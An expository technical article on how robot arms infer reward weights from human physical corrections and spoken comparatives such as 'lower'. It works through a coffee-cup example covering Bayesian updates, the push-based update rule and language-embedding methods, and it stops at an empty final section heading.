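# Physical and spoken corrections as evidence about a robot's reward weights

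## What are reward weights, and what can a correction reveal about them?

A robot arm that works beside people usually plans its own motions, and those people do not always like the result. The arm may lift a cup too high or pass too close to something that must stay dry. A person can respond with a physical correction, which is a push or pull on the moving arm, or with a spoken comparative, a word such as "lower" or "slower" that asks for more or less of something relative to the current motion. For about a decade, roboticists have treated such corrections as evidence about the robot's reward weights, the numbers that set how much each property of a motion counts when the robot chooses how to move. A robot that changes its weights moves differently after the person lets go or stops talking, and perhaps in later tasks too.

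### Features, weights and the planned motion

A feature is a measurable property of a motion. Engineers write features by hand or fit them to data. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three hand-written features for an arm that moves cups onto a table near a laptop. The first adds up the squared speed along the path, the second adds up the distance to the table, and the third is a penalty that is zero outside a sphere around the laptop and grows as the arm moves further inside it.

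The reward is a single score for a whole motion. When the reward is linear, the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products, so R = θ·Φ, where Φ is the list of features of the motion and θ is the list of reward weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this form for pushes, and Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use it for pushes and speech together. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the weighted sum because it keeps the computation feasible and the result readable, and because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, the laptop penalty bends sharply at the edge of the sphere, but the robot still multiplies it by a single weight.

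In an invented example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past an open laptop. The features of its motion are lowness, slowness and distance from the laptop. Each is averaged over the motion and scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means as low, as slow or as far away as possible. The robot's weights, in that order, are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the person's are (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Only the lowness weights differ, so the person wants only a lower path. The difference is 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.36.

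A planner turns weights into a motion. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) defines it as a function that takes in a set of weights and returns the path with the highest reward. A real planner searches a huge range of paths. Three are enough to show the principle:

| Motion | Lowness | Slowness | Distance from laptop | Reward, robot's weights | Reward, person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
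| High arc | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Low path | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Skim over the table | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Using its own weights, the robot takes the high arc. Under the person's weights, the high arc earns 0.21 less reward than the low path, a loss that researchers call regret. The person still doesn't want the lowest possible motion, because skimming over the table loses more reward in speed and clearance than it gains in lowness. The weight of 0.8 on lowness determines how it trades off against the other features.

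### Why only the proportions count

If all three of the robot's weights are multiplied by ten, the rewards in the table become 5.4, 5.1 and 3.6, and the high arc still has the highest reward. Any positive multiplier keeps the rewards in the same order because it scales them all by the same factor. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that behaves optimally in any environment, and compared the multiplier to a choice between dollars and cents. As Shi and Knox put it, n weights therefore contain only n−1 free numbers, so the three weights in the cup example contain two.

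The weights (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.125, 0.075) produce identical behaviour because each weight in the second set is a quarter of the corresponding weight in the first. Caring four times as much about lowness is therefore the same preference as caring a quarter as much about speed and the laptop. "Only the lowness weight should change" makes sense because the other two weights stay fixed, so the change can be measured relative to them.

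Researchers fix the scale of the weights in different ways. Losey and colleagues hold the weight on velocity constant in their simulations and let the others vary. Bobu and colleagues require the weights, treated as a vector, to have length 1. To score what a robot has learned, Abi Nader and colleagues normalise the learned and true weights, then take the mean squared difference, which they call NMSE. If normalising means scaling to length 1, the cup robot starts with an NMSE of about 0.12. The raw figure of 0.36 is easier to work out by hand, but it would change if someone scaled all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the preferences unchanged.

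### From disturbance to information

For a long time, pushing a robot had no effect on its reward weights. Control engineers wanted the arm to be safe to touch, and Losey and colleagues describe the main ways they tried to achieve this. A robot can resist the force and hold its path, or go slack and let the person lead. Impedance control, the most common method, combines the two. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) compares it to a spring, since the arm gives way when a person pushes it and moves back when they let go.

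The arm returns because its control law balances the person's force against the arm's deviation from its planned path, with set amounts of stiffness, damping and inertia. Once the force drops to zero, the arm settles back onto that path. In the cup example, a person could press the arm down towards the table repeatedly, and it would rise again each time. This response is sensible if the robot's weights are right, because the push then only disturbs a correct motion.

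Losey and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that people mostly push a robot on purpose because they think it is doing something wrong. A plan that seems wrong to the person suggests that the robot's weights are wrong, so the robot should treat the push as an observation about θ and replan the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues also argue for learning weights rather than just copying the corrected path, because weights carry over to new situations. A robot that has learned to pass closer to one table will also pass closer to the next.

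Their first user study compared the two treatments on a seven-joint arm. Ten participants corrected the arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to a table, and steering it around a laptop. In all three, participants used less effort and spent less time in contact with the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it used only impedance control. The result is solid for these tasks, but they were fairly easy. Each had a single unknown weight, and the researchers chose its correct value and showed participants the motion to aim for. The study therefore shows that people can teach a given objective by pushing, but it did not test whether the robot could discover a preference that only the participant knew.

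The older control methods are still in use. The learning robot in that study followed each new plan with impedance control, so that it stayed compliant when a person pushed it. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) continues the control tradition with a design that estimates persistent disturbances and compensates for them in advance. Learning adds a layer above the controller, and what that layer should infer from a given correction is still an open question.

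### Updating a belief about the weights

The robot cannot observe the person's weights, so it keeps a belief about them: a probability for every set of weights it considers possible. The belief before a correction is the prior. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given set of weights would make the correction that the robot has just received. Bayes' rule combines the two. With c for the correction,

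P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ)

For each set of weights, the robot multiplies its prior belief in those weights by the likelihood of the correction under them. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The likelihood requires a model of how people correct robots. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people are more likely to choose better corrections. The probability of a correction rises exponentially with its reward, and a number β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best correction.

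Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this model covers both pushes and words. The person picks one option from an unstated set, either the pushes they could have given or the things they could have said. The robot needs a rule that maps each option to motions, because only motions have a reward. With that rule, the robot can treat both kinds of correction as the same sort of evidence. Abi Nader and colleagues do this by multiplying the prior by one likelihood for the push and one for the utterance to get their posterior.

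The cup example shows how quickly corrections change such a belief. Suppose the robot considers only two sets of weights, and gives its own a prior probability of 0.9 and the person's true weights 0.1. The person then makes a correction that amounts to choosing the low path over the high arc. With β = 10, someone with the robot's weights would make that choice 43% of the time, because the two motions score almost equally under those weights. Someone with the person's weights would make it 89% of the time. The correction therefore raises the probability of the true weights from 0.10 to 0.19. Three such corrections raise it to about 0.50, if each counts as independent evidence.

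The same formula also covers the view that pushes are disturbances. Losey and colleagues point out that treating pushes as random amounts to using a uniform likelihood, which makes every push equally probable whatever the person wants. The robot's belief then stays the same as its prior, so it learns nothing from the push. In practice, a full belief over many weights is too slow to compute while someone is pushing the arm, so their robot keeps only its best estimate and updates it after each push.

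Bobu and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Large weights and a very consistent person therefore lead to the same predictions. A series of firm, consistent corrections can make the robot more certain of the weights' proportions, but it cannot reveal how strongly the person feels in absolute terms.

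A correction gives only partial information even about the proportions between the weights. Jeon and colleagues explain that, for a linear reward, one comparison between two motions divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. If the other two weights are held at 0.5 and 0.3, a person's reliable preference for the low path over the high arc shows that the lowness weight exceeds 0.275. If the person also prefers the low path to skimming over the table, the weight is below 0.95. Any value between these bounds fits, including 0.3 and 0.8. Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity, which more observations in new settings can reduce, from the ambiguity of scale, which no observation can resolve.

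A correction is also local. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) treat it as evidence that the new motion is better than the one it replaced from the moment of correction onward, not that it is the best possible motion. In 876 corrections from 120 people, they found that the timing of the intervention was also evidence, because the robot's behavior leading up to a correction helped predict when people would intervene.

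The robot's list of features sets a harder limit on what a correction can reveal. In one case that Bobu and colleagues simulated, a demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Its belief correctly spread over all the weights at low β, because no weighting of the features it had could explain the motion. Their method treats a low β as a warning that the robot's features may not explain the input. A robot with a fixed β would have treated the same demonstration as evidence about its existing features and changed their weights.

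Spoken corrections may do more than pushes to fix the set of features a robot considers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system that uses them to add missing features, broaden narrow ones and mask irrelevant ones. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any movement of the arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of a rule about where one object should stand relative to another.

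### Four points of comparison

Pushes and spoken comparatives can now stand side by side, since both are evidence about the same θ. They differ on four points.

Direction means which weights should change, and whether they should go up or down. In the cup example, only the lowness weight should change, and it should go up. A push rarely singles out one weight. Ngui and colleagues observe that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have meant any of these. The word "lower" identifies a single feature, if the robot connects the word to the right one.

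Magnitude is how far the weights should move in that direction. Here, the lowness weight should rise by 0.6 relative to two weights that stay fixed. The robot can measure the distance of a push in centimetres, but it still has to convert that distance into a change in a weight. A spoken correction such as "lower" doesn't specify a distance.

The effort a person puts into a correction matters for their comfort and also affects what the robot infers about the reward weights. Losey and colleagues include an effort penalty in the person's reward, which lowers the reward for large pushes, because people would rather have the robot do the task properly without their help.

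Persistence is how long a correction should govern behaviour, whether for this moment, this task, or later tasks too. Someone who says "lower" as the cup passes the laptop may want only this cup carried lower, or every cup the arm carries from then on. Losey and colleagues allow that a person's weights can differ from task to task and even from day to day. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who wants partly to get the right action now and partly to describe their general preferences, with a single number setting the balance.

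## How does a robot turn a push into new weights?

A push reaches the robot as extra torque at its joints, while the reward weights are numbers in its planner. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for using that torque to update the weights, which Losey and colleagues extended in the journal version. The last step is a single addition, which a robot can carry out while the person's hand is still on its arm. To make the update that simple, the researchers replaced an intractable problem with a series of easier ones, losing something each time.

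### The weights as a hidden state

The method starts from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without observing the full state. The state consists of the robot's joint positions and velocities, which the robot can measure, and the person's weights θ, which are hidden from it. At each time step the robot applies torque to its joints, and the person may add torque by pushing. The reward for that step is the weighted sum of the features minus the effort penalty λ‖u‖², where u is the person's force and λ is a positive constant.

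A push is an unusual observation of θ because, unlike a camera image, it moves the arm. It also lowers the reward. A robot that solved the POMDP exactly would predict later pushes and include them in its plans, so it might leave part of the job to the person. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to use pushes only as evidence about θ.

To learn from a push, the robot needs to know how likely that push is under each set of weights. In the exact model, the probability of a push rises exponentially with Q, the total reward that would follow if the arm made the combined movement now and then behaved perfectly under the weights θ. The robot has to solve a separate control problem to calculate Q for each candidate θ. For a seven-joint arm and three features, the state has 17 dimensions. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy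 problem with a four-dimensional state.

The researchers therefore have the robot plan as if it will know θ exactly from the next time step on, an approximation called QMDP. This separates learning from acting, so the robot updates its estimate after a push and otherwise plans as if it were alone. It also removes any reason to experiment. A robot that was unsure about lowness could dip the cup slightly to see whether the person still objected, but under QMDP it never tries this because it expects to know the answer at the next time step.

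The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief, so it doesn't record how uncertain that estimate is. It also plans one path instead of a policy, which would specify what to do from every possible state. A path doesn't specify what to do once a push has moved the arm off it, so the robot uses impedance control to bring the arm back, and replans after each update. Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the task, even though the arm has already covered part of the route. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the person could not feel where the robot planned to go.

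### From one force to a whole path

A force at one moment has no lowness or slowness, because the features describe whole motions. The robot therefore constructs the path that the person presumably had in mind:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path, written as a list of waypoints, and ξ_h is the path the person intended. U lists the person's force at each time step, with zeros for all but the current one. The number μ converts force into displacement, and the matrix A determines how far the displacement spreads along the path.

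For example, a path might have five waypoints between fixed endpoints, and a person might push the middle one down by 9 cm. If A is the identity matrix, only that waypoint moves, which leaves a spike in the path. The journal version uses a matrix that compares paths by their velocities, which ties each waypoint to its neighbours. The five waypoints then move down by 3, 6, 9, 6 and 3 cm. The 2017 version compares accelerations instead, which rounds off the corner in the middle. Either way, the person chose only the middle waypoint's displacement, and the other four follow from the engineer's choice of A.

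Researchers also choose other settings. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons bend only the part of the trajectory between the moment of contact and the end of a fixed window. Their robot ignores forces below 4.5 newtons. They set μ to a moderate 0.5 because a smaller value would make people push harder to get the same bend.

This step doesn't distinguish a local preference from a general one. A person who wants the cup lower only beside the laptop may push with the same force at the same moment as someone who wants it lower all the way, and the robot will construct the same path for both. Losey and colleagues add that learning preferences about a motion's timing would require a different way of inferring the intended path. This affects features such as slowness, which a person may find hard to express by pushing anyway.

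In the cup example, the person presses the arm down in the middle of the high arc. The bent path is lower. It is also shorter, so the arm moves slightly more slowly to cover it in the same time. The path also passes closer to the laptop. The features change from (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.7, 0.3), so the feature difference ΔΦ is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3). The bent path is not one of the three motions that the example's planner can choose from.

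### The likelihood of a push

With a whole intended path in hand, the robot no longer needs Q. It can apply the noisily rational model to paths:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The second term is the effort penalty. It uses the squared distance between the two paths in place of the squared force, which works because displacement is proportional to force in the deformation formula.

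The sign ∝ hides a difficulty. To compare one θ with another, the robot must divide by the total over every path the person could have pushed towards, and that total is different for each θ. The researchers estimate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around the planned path so that the integral has a simple answer. The likelihood becomes

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

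Under this approximation, the likelihood has no maximum. The robot compares the corrected path only with its own plan, so any θ that favours the correction fits even better when doubled. With the exact likelihood, the robot compares the push it felt with the pushes it would expect from a person with weights θ. Once θ predicts the push well, raising the weights further makes the fit worse.

The prior restrains the update by making weights far from the robot's initial weights improbable. It is a bell curve with variance α, centred on those initial values.

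### The update

After one push, the robot looks for the θ that makes

θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

as large as possible. The effort penalty has dropped out because it contains no θ, even though people who want to save effort may push less far than they would like the arm to go. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ = (θ − θ_old) / α, which rearranges to

new θ = old θ + α × ΔΦ

The robot raises or lowers each feature's weight in proportion to how much the correction raised or lowered that feature along the path. The variance of the prior serves as the step size. The robot can repeat the update at every time step while the person pushes, but the cup example uses one update for the whole push.

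With a step of 1, the lowness weight rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the slowness weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the weight on distance from the laptop falls from 0.3 to 0.0. The squared error against the person's weights (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) drops from 0.36 to 0.11, of which 0.09 comes from the fall in the laptop weight.

Although the error falls, the new weights make the robot pass closer to the laptop. The high arc now scores 0.57, the low path 0.79 and the skim over the table 0.81, so the robot chooses the skim, which is the closest of the three to the laptop. Its regret under the person's weights still falls, from 0.21 to 0.03, because the skim is low. But the person only wanted a lower path, and the robot has also learned to disregard the laptop. This unintended learning comes from feature coupling, as pressing the arm down also brought it closer to the laptop. Losey and colleagues have a variant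 that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which would have left the laptop weight unchanged here.

The method also loses information in two ways when a person pushes repeatedly. First, multiplying the bell-curve prior by the approximate likelihood shifts the curve but leaves its width unchanged, so the robot never becomes more certain, and for the same ΔΦ the tenth push moves the weights as far as the first. Second, the derivation treats pushes as independent given θ. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that people often need several corrections for an intricate task, and that these are interconnected. A nudge away from the laptop just after a press downward may only undo a side effect of the press, but the robot counts it as new evidence.

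Bajcsy and colleagues show that two earlier methods with different starting points can produce the same update. Online Maximum Margin Planning, which learns from complete demonstrations, does so if the robot treats the bent path as a new demonstration. Coactive learning, in which a person improves the robot's proposal a little at a time, does so if the correction changes only one waypoint. This agreement supports using the update as a learning rule, but it is not evidence that people push in the way the model assumes.

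Losey and colleagues measured part of the performance lost by approximating in a simulation where a point robot carried a cup across a plane. They compared the real-time method with a fuller QMDP solution that kept a belief over two possible values of a single weight. When the simulated person pushed as the model predicts, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the real-time method. The researchers call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that does not learn. That seems fair for this task, but the fuller solution also assumed that θ would be known at the next step, so the comparison could not measure the effect of that assumption. Because only one weight was unknown, the push also could not change the robot's estimate of a weight that was already right.

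Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights or could just adopt the bent path as its new plan. The robot that learned weights avoided a laptop without help after four corrections. The plan of the robot that only adopted the bent path became a series of local detours, and the simulated person had to make more corrections to get the path they wanted.

### A push as a comparison

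The update depends on both the size and direction of ΔΦ, so a push that raises lowness by 0.5 moves the weight twice as far as one that raises it by 0.25. A more cautious robot could ignore the size and conclude only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, build a learner on comparisons like this. Their robot compares the corrected stretch of motion with the stretch it replaced and with randomly bent copies of the correction, then trains a reward model to score the person's version higher each time. Using the bent copies brings back a stronger assumption, that the correction is better than similar motions as well as the motion it replaced.

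Their reward model is a neural network that scores the robot's states directly, so the robot needs no list of features. But θ then stands for the network's internal parameters, none of which corresponds to "lowness", so nobody can read off how a push changed the laptop weight. The robot also waits until its next attempt to use what it has learned, whereas the 2017 method changes the motion in progress.

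Mehta and Losey tested the learner with 15 simulated people who taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup close to a table or around a laptop. After two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, the network performed about as well as a Bayesian learner that had all the relevant features from the start. It did worse when every input was a correction. A correction covers only a small part of the task, so a learner that starts with no features probably needs demonstrations to learn the rest.

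We can also apply the comparison to the cup robot's weighted sum. Under the old weights, the bent path scores 0.60 and the high arc 0.54. With β = 1, as in the push likelihood above, the predicted probability of the person's preference is 0.515. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights by (1 − 0.515)ΔΦ = 0.485ΔΦ, about half of the full update.

| | Lowness weight | Slowness weight | Laptop weight | Squared error | Motion chosen |
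|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | High arc |
| After the full update | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.11 | Skim over the table |
| After the comparison step | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Low path |
| Person's weights | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Low path |

The comparison step leaves a larger error but leads the planner to the path the person wants, only because the step is shorter. All three weights still move in the same proportions, so the robot still treats the approach to the laptop as something the person asked for. The weights that ignore the laptop predict the ranking with probability 0.60, slightly better than the 0.59 from the person's own weights. The comparison's advantage appears over many pushes, because as the weights come to predict what the person prefers, the shortfall shrinks and so do the steps.

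Wang and Fitzgerald keep the ranking but don't use the bent copies. They tried comparing the corrected motion with the one it replaced in two ways, by the average value of each motion and point by point at 30 matching points. They then measured the mismatch between each version's guess about the task's goal and the real goal, using KL divergence, where lower is better. The point-by-point version scored 0.07 and the averaged one 0.70, probably because averaging removes information about where along the path the correction mattered.

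Those scores come from neural networks. When Wang and Fitzgerald used a weighted sum of features, the point-by-point mismatch rose to 1.57. This is a reason for caution about linear rewards, although their features described how the arm moved towards a possible goal, such as its alignment and progress. A weighted sum may do better with features that people care about directly, such as height.

### What the timing of a push adds

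The 2017 method uses the moment of contact only to determine where the path bends, but the timing may also help the robot work out what the person wants.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this with data from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it placed shaped blocks into matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would intervene if the block belonged at a given position. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate the right position from when people actually intervened.

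They combined this evidence with where the person gripped the arm and the direction in which they first moved it. For corrections that began within the first 90% of the motion, the combination located the goal better than either source alone. When later corrections were included, the combination did worse than the spatial evidence alone. Timing also added nothing when the robot knew where the person had let go, since people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing therefore helps the robot guess the goal earlier, which could let it start helping before the push is over. The study inferred positions from recorded data, so it leaves open whether timing would improve estimates of reward weights.

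The results also show that seven properties of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than a Boltzmann measure of optimality alone. That measure used only path length, so the finding counts against only a narrow version of the noisily rational model. Still, it suggests that people step in for reasons that a single efficiency score doesn't capture.

Wang and Fitzgerald turn the moments before a push into more rankings by assuming that the person liked each moment less than the one before it. A model trained on these rankings predicted the time left until the intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, the lowest of the versions they compared. Adding the rankings from after the intervention gave the lowest error in inferring the goal, but the improvement over the best single source was not statistically significant. They have not yet used the learned values to control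 a robot.

Pang and colleagues measured how long people take to react to a robot's errors. Eight participants watched an arm insert pegs, pour from a cup, and draw on a whiteboard and erase the result, with errors planted in most trials. Participants typically intervened two to four seconds after an error began. By then the arm has moved on, so a push marks where the person acted rather than where the error began. In a 15-second motion like those in the first user study by Losey and colleagues, that delay would cover between an eighth and a quarter of the path.

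Because of this delay, Pang and colleagues also treated the motion before the push as an example of "what not to do". Their robot learns a map of where it should spend its time, rather than reward weights, and the bad example counts negatively in that map. In a cup-delivery task, after one demonstration and four corrections, including the bad examples reduced the error in the cup's angle by about 20% compared with learning from the bent path alone. The improvement was slight in a whiteboard-cleaning task.

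The same participants also pushed the arm when it was doing nothing wrong. They spent about as long correcting these motions as faulty ones, and sometimes pushed harder than they did against errors that would have ruined the task. Pang and colleagues suspect that people had come to expect mistakes, which is plausible, since at least three in four trials contained one. A robot that learned from those pushes with the 2017 update would have changed weights that were already correct.

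## How does a robot turn "lower" or "slower" into new weights?

Unlike a push, the word "lower" gives the robot no force to measure. The robot can work out which weight to raise, but it has to get the size of the change from somewhere else.

### Comparatives and other remarks

People say many things to a robot that aren't comparatives. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) divide remarks to a learner into three types. Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", praises or criticises what the learner just did. Imperative feedback names something the learner should have done instead. Descriptive feedback gives information about the features, as in "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen".

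In a study of how often people use each type of feedback, 104 pairs of people played an online game. One player, the learner, collected coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent messages after every round. About 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative. Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

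The types of remark differ in which features they refer to. After the cup robot's high arc, "good job" would refer to all the features of that motion, (0.3, 0.6, 0.6). "You should have taken the low path" would refer to (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), and "I like cups carried low" to lowness alone, (1, 0, 0). Sumers and colleagues use standard software to score how positive a remark is, then fit the weights θ so that θ·f is close to that score, where f is the list of features the remark refers to. The magnitude of the weights therefore depends on the tone, and warmer praise leads to higher weights.

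A spoken comparative most resembles a description because it names a feature, but "lower" is relative to the robot's current motion, while a description is meant to hold whatever the robot is doing. The person in the cup example would say "lower" about the high arc and might say "higher" about the skim over the table. A robot that treated both words as descriptions would record that low is good and then that high is good.

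"Lower" also has no positive or negative tone to score. Sumers and colleagues built a "pragmatic" learner that gives neutral remarks a fixed positive score, so the engineer chooses the magnitude that the remark lacks. This learner also reduces the weight of every feature a remark leaves out, on the assumption that people mention what matters. In live games with new participants, it earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for a version without these assumptions. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they could see their score.

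Reducing the unmentioned weights makes sense for a learner that starts with no information about what the teacher values. The cup robot already has weights, and a person who says only "lower" may have left out the laptop because the distance to it was fine. If the robot reduced the laptop weight because the person didn't mention it, the word would cause the same unintended learning as the push.

### What "lower" rules out

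The simplest reading of "lower" is that the person's lowness weight is above the robot's, which is 0.2. Like a comparison between two motions, this reading divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one half, here the half where the lowness weight is 0.2 or less. The remaining half contains both (0.21, 0.5, 0.3) and the person's weights, (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), and "lower" gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

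The robot still has to choose a point in that half. One way is to take a step along the lowness axis:

new θ = old θ + step × (1, 0, 0)

With a step of 0.3, the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and the planner switches to the low path. The slowness and laptop weights stay the same, which was not possible with the push.

The word "lower" does not specify the step size of 0.3, though. In this example, any step between 0.075 and 0.75 produces the low path. With a smaller step, the arm stays on the high arc and the person sees no response. With a larger one, the arm skims over the table. Some later systems use a language model to output the step size as a number.

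This reading also assumes that the robot's other weights are right. Suppose a person's weights are (0.2, 0.5, 0), so they don't care about the laptop. Under those weights, the low path earns 0.39 and the high arc 0.36, so this person would also say "lower", even though their lowness weight matches the robot's. If the robot raised its lowness weight in response, it would produce the motion they want, but that weight would no longer match theirs.

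Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, work out the half-space reading formally for corrections that have a direction but no specified size, such as "go left". They assume only that a small change in the corrected direction would improve the motion under the person's true weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its rate of improvement is one too, so the assumption becomes a linear inequality:

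θ·h > 0

Here h lists how fast each feature changes when the motion shifts in the corrected direction. The full version adds a constant for any part of the objective that has no unknown weight. The boundary passes through the robot's current weights because the planned motion is already the best one under them, so a tiny change to it in any direction barely changes its reward.

For a word that names a feature, h can be (1, 0, 0). Jin and colleagues instead define corrections as changes to the robot's motor inputs, so their h includes every feature that the change affects. If a robot translated "lower" into a downward nudge of the arm, the correction would couple features just as a push does.

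Their method needs no step size. The engineer sets upper and lower bounds on each weight, and after every correction the robot moves its guess to the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region that remains. This choice of centre guarantees that, with three weights, each correction removes at least a third of the remaining volume, whichever direction the person chooses.

The bounds partly determine how much the weights change, as the step size did before. Suppose the cup robot's other two weights are fixed and the lowness weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. "Lower" rules out values below 0.2, so the robot sets the weight to the midpoint of the remaining range, 0.6, and takes the low path. If the engineer had set the upper bound at 2, the robot would have set the weight to 1.1 and moved just above the table.

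Jin and colleagues ignore the size of corrections because they think people find size hard to judge. When the robot's motion is already close to what a person wants, only small corrections improve it, but about half of all directions still point the right way. They tested this on a simulated pendulum by comparing their method with an update that adds a multiple of ΔΦ, as in the push method. With the largest of three correction sizes, the ΔΦ update approached the right motion, then got sharply worse after about 30 corrections. With slightly smaller corrections, it did not get sharply worse, which supports their explanation that the larger corrections overshot.

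The simulated person in that test always pointed the right way, but a real person sometimes says the wrong word, and a single wrong cut can permanently discard the true weights. Jin and colleagues suggest averaging several corrections before each cut, which helps if the errors are occasional. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) also cuts away weights, and adds a way to detect that the initial range never contained the right ones.

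### Learning what a phrase refers to

All of this assumes the robot has a feature for lowness and connects the word "lower" to it. Sumers and colleagues connected words to features with handwritten patterns that matched synonyms such as "pink" and "magenta", which was enough for a game with a few coloured shapes. Yang, Jun and colleagues trained a model to make the connection in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024).

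Their training data consists of pairs of motions, each labeled with a phrase that describes how the second motion differs from the first. The phrase does not express a preference, so "move faster" is the right label if the second motion is faster, even if the user wants the robot to slow down.

One neural network turns each motion, recorded as camera images and readings from the robot's own sensors, into a list of numbers called an embedding. An existing language model, T5, turns the phrase into another embedding. Both are points in a shared space, and training adjusts the two networks until the phrase points in the direction from the first motion to the second. For motions A and B with embeddings φ_A and φ_B, and a phrase with embedding ψ, the alignment loss is

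L = −log sigmoid(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The loss is small when the phrase and the change between the motions point the same way.

The axes of the learned space have no names, so this example uses the cup robot's three features as axes instead. The change from the high arc to the low path is (0.4, −0.1, −0.2). If the embedding of "lower" is (1, 0, 0), its dot product with that change is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60. "Higher", at (−1, 0, 0), gets 0.40. Training on this pair with the label "lower" would raise the probability for "lower".

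Without a penalty on length, the model could reduce its loss on every pair it already got right just by making the phrase embeddings longer. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss that penalises motion embeddings longer than 1 and phrase embeddings whose length is far from 1. This penalty later affects how strongly a phrase changes the reward.

### From a phrase to a preference

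To learn what one person wants, the robot shows a motion and asks for a comparative phrase. It adds the phrase's embedding to the motion's to get an imagined improvement:

φ_improved = φ_shown + ψ

The resulting feature values may not match any real motion. For the cup robot, adding "lower" to the high arc gives (1.3, 0.6, 0.6), which is lower than the scale allows but leaves speed and clearance unchanged. A push can't produce these values because the features are coupled.

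The robot then assumes that the person prefers the imagined motion to the one it showed. Yang and colleagues express this with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational model applied to a choice between two options:

P(improved preferred to shown) = exp(r_improved) / (exp(r_improved) + exp(r_shown))

Here r is the reward the robot currently assigns to each motion. In their system, a neural network computes r from the embedding, and training makes the stated preferences more probable.

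For the cup robot, the imagined motion's weighted sum is 0.2 higher than the high arc's under the old weights, so the model gives the person's preference a probability of 0.55. One gradient step of size 1 raises the lowness weight by 0.45, to 0.65, and leaves the other two unchanged. The squared error falls to 0.02. Treating the push as a comparison in the same way changed all three weights.

The length of the phrase embedding largely determines the size of that change. If "lower" had a length of 2, the same gradient step would raise the lowness weight by 0.80 and the arm would skim over the table. The method keeps every phrase close to length 1, which largely fixes the step size. The learning rate and the amount of training determine the rest, so the person has little influence on it. Yang and colleagues' phrase list for one task puts "Move faster" and "Make sure to go much faster, rather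 than slower" under the same change in speed, so training on these labels would do little to make the model treat "much" as a larger change.

With a weighted sum, the reward of the shown motion cancels out of the comparison, so "lower" changes the weights in the same way whether the person was watching the high arc or the skim. A neural network can avoid this limitation by learning a reward that rises as the arm comes down and falls again once it is too low.

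### What the person chose not to say

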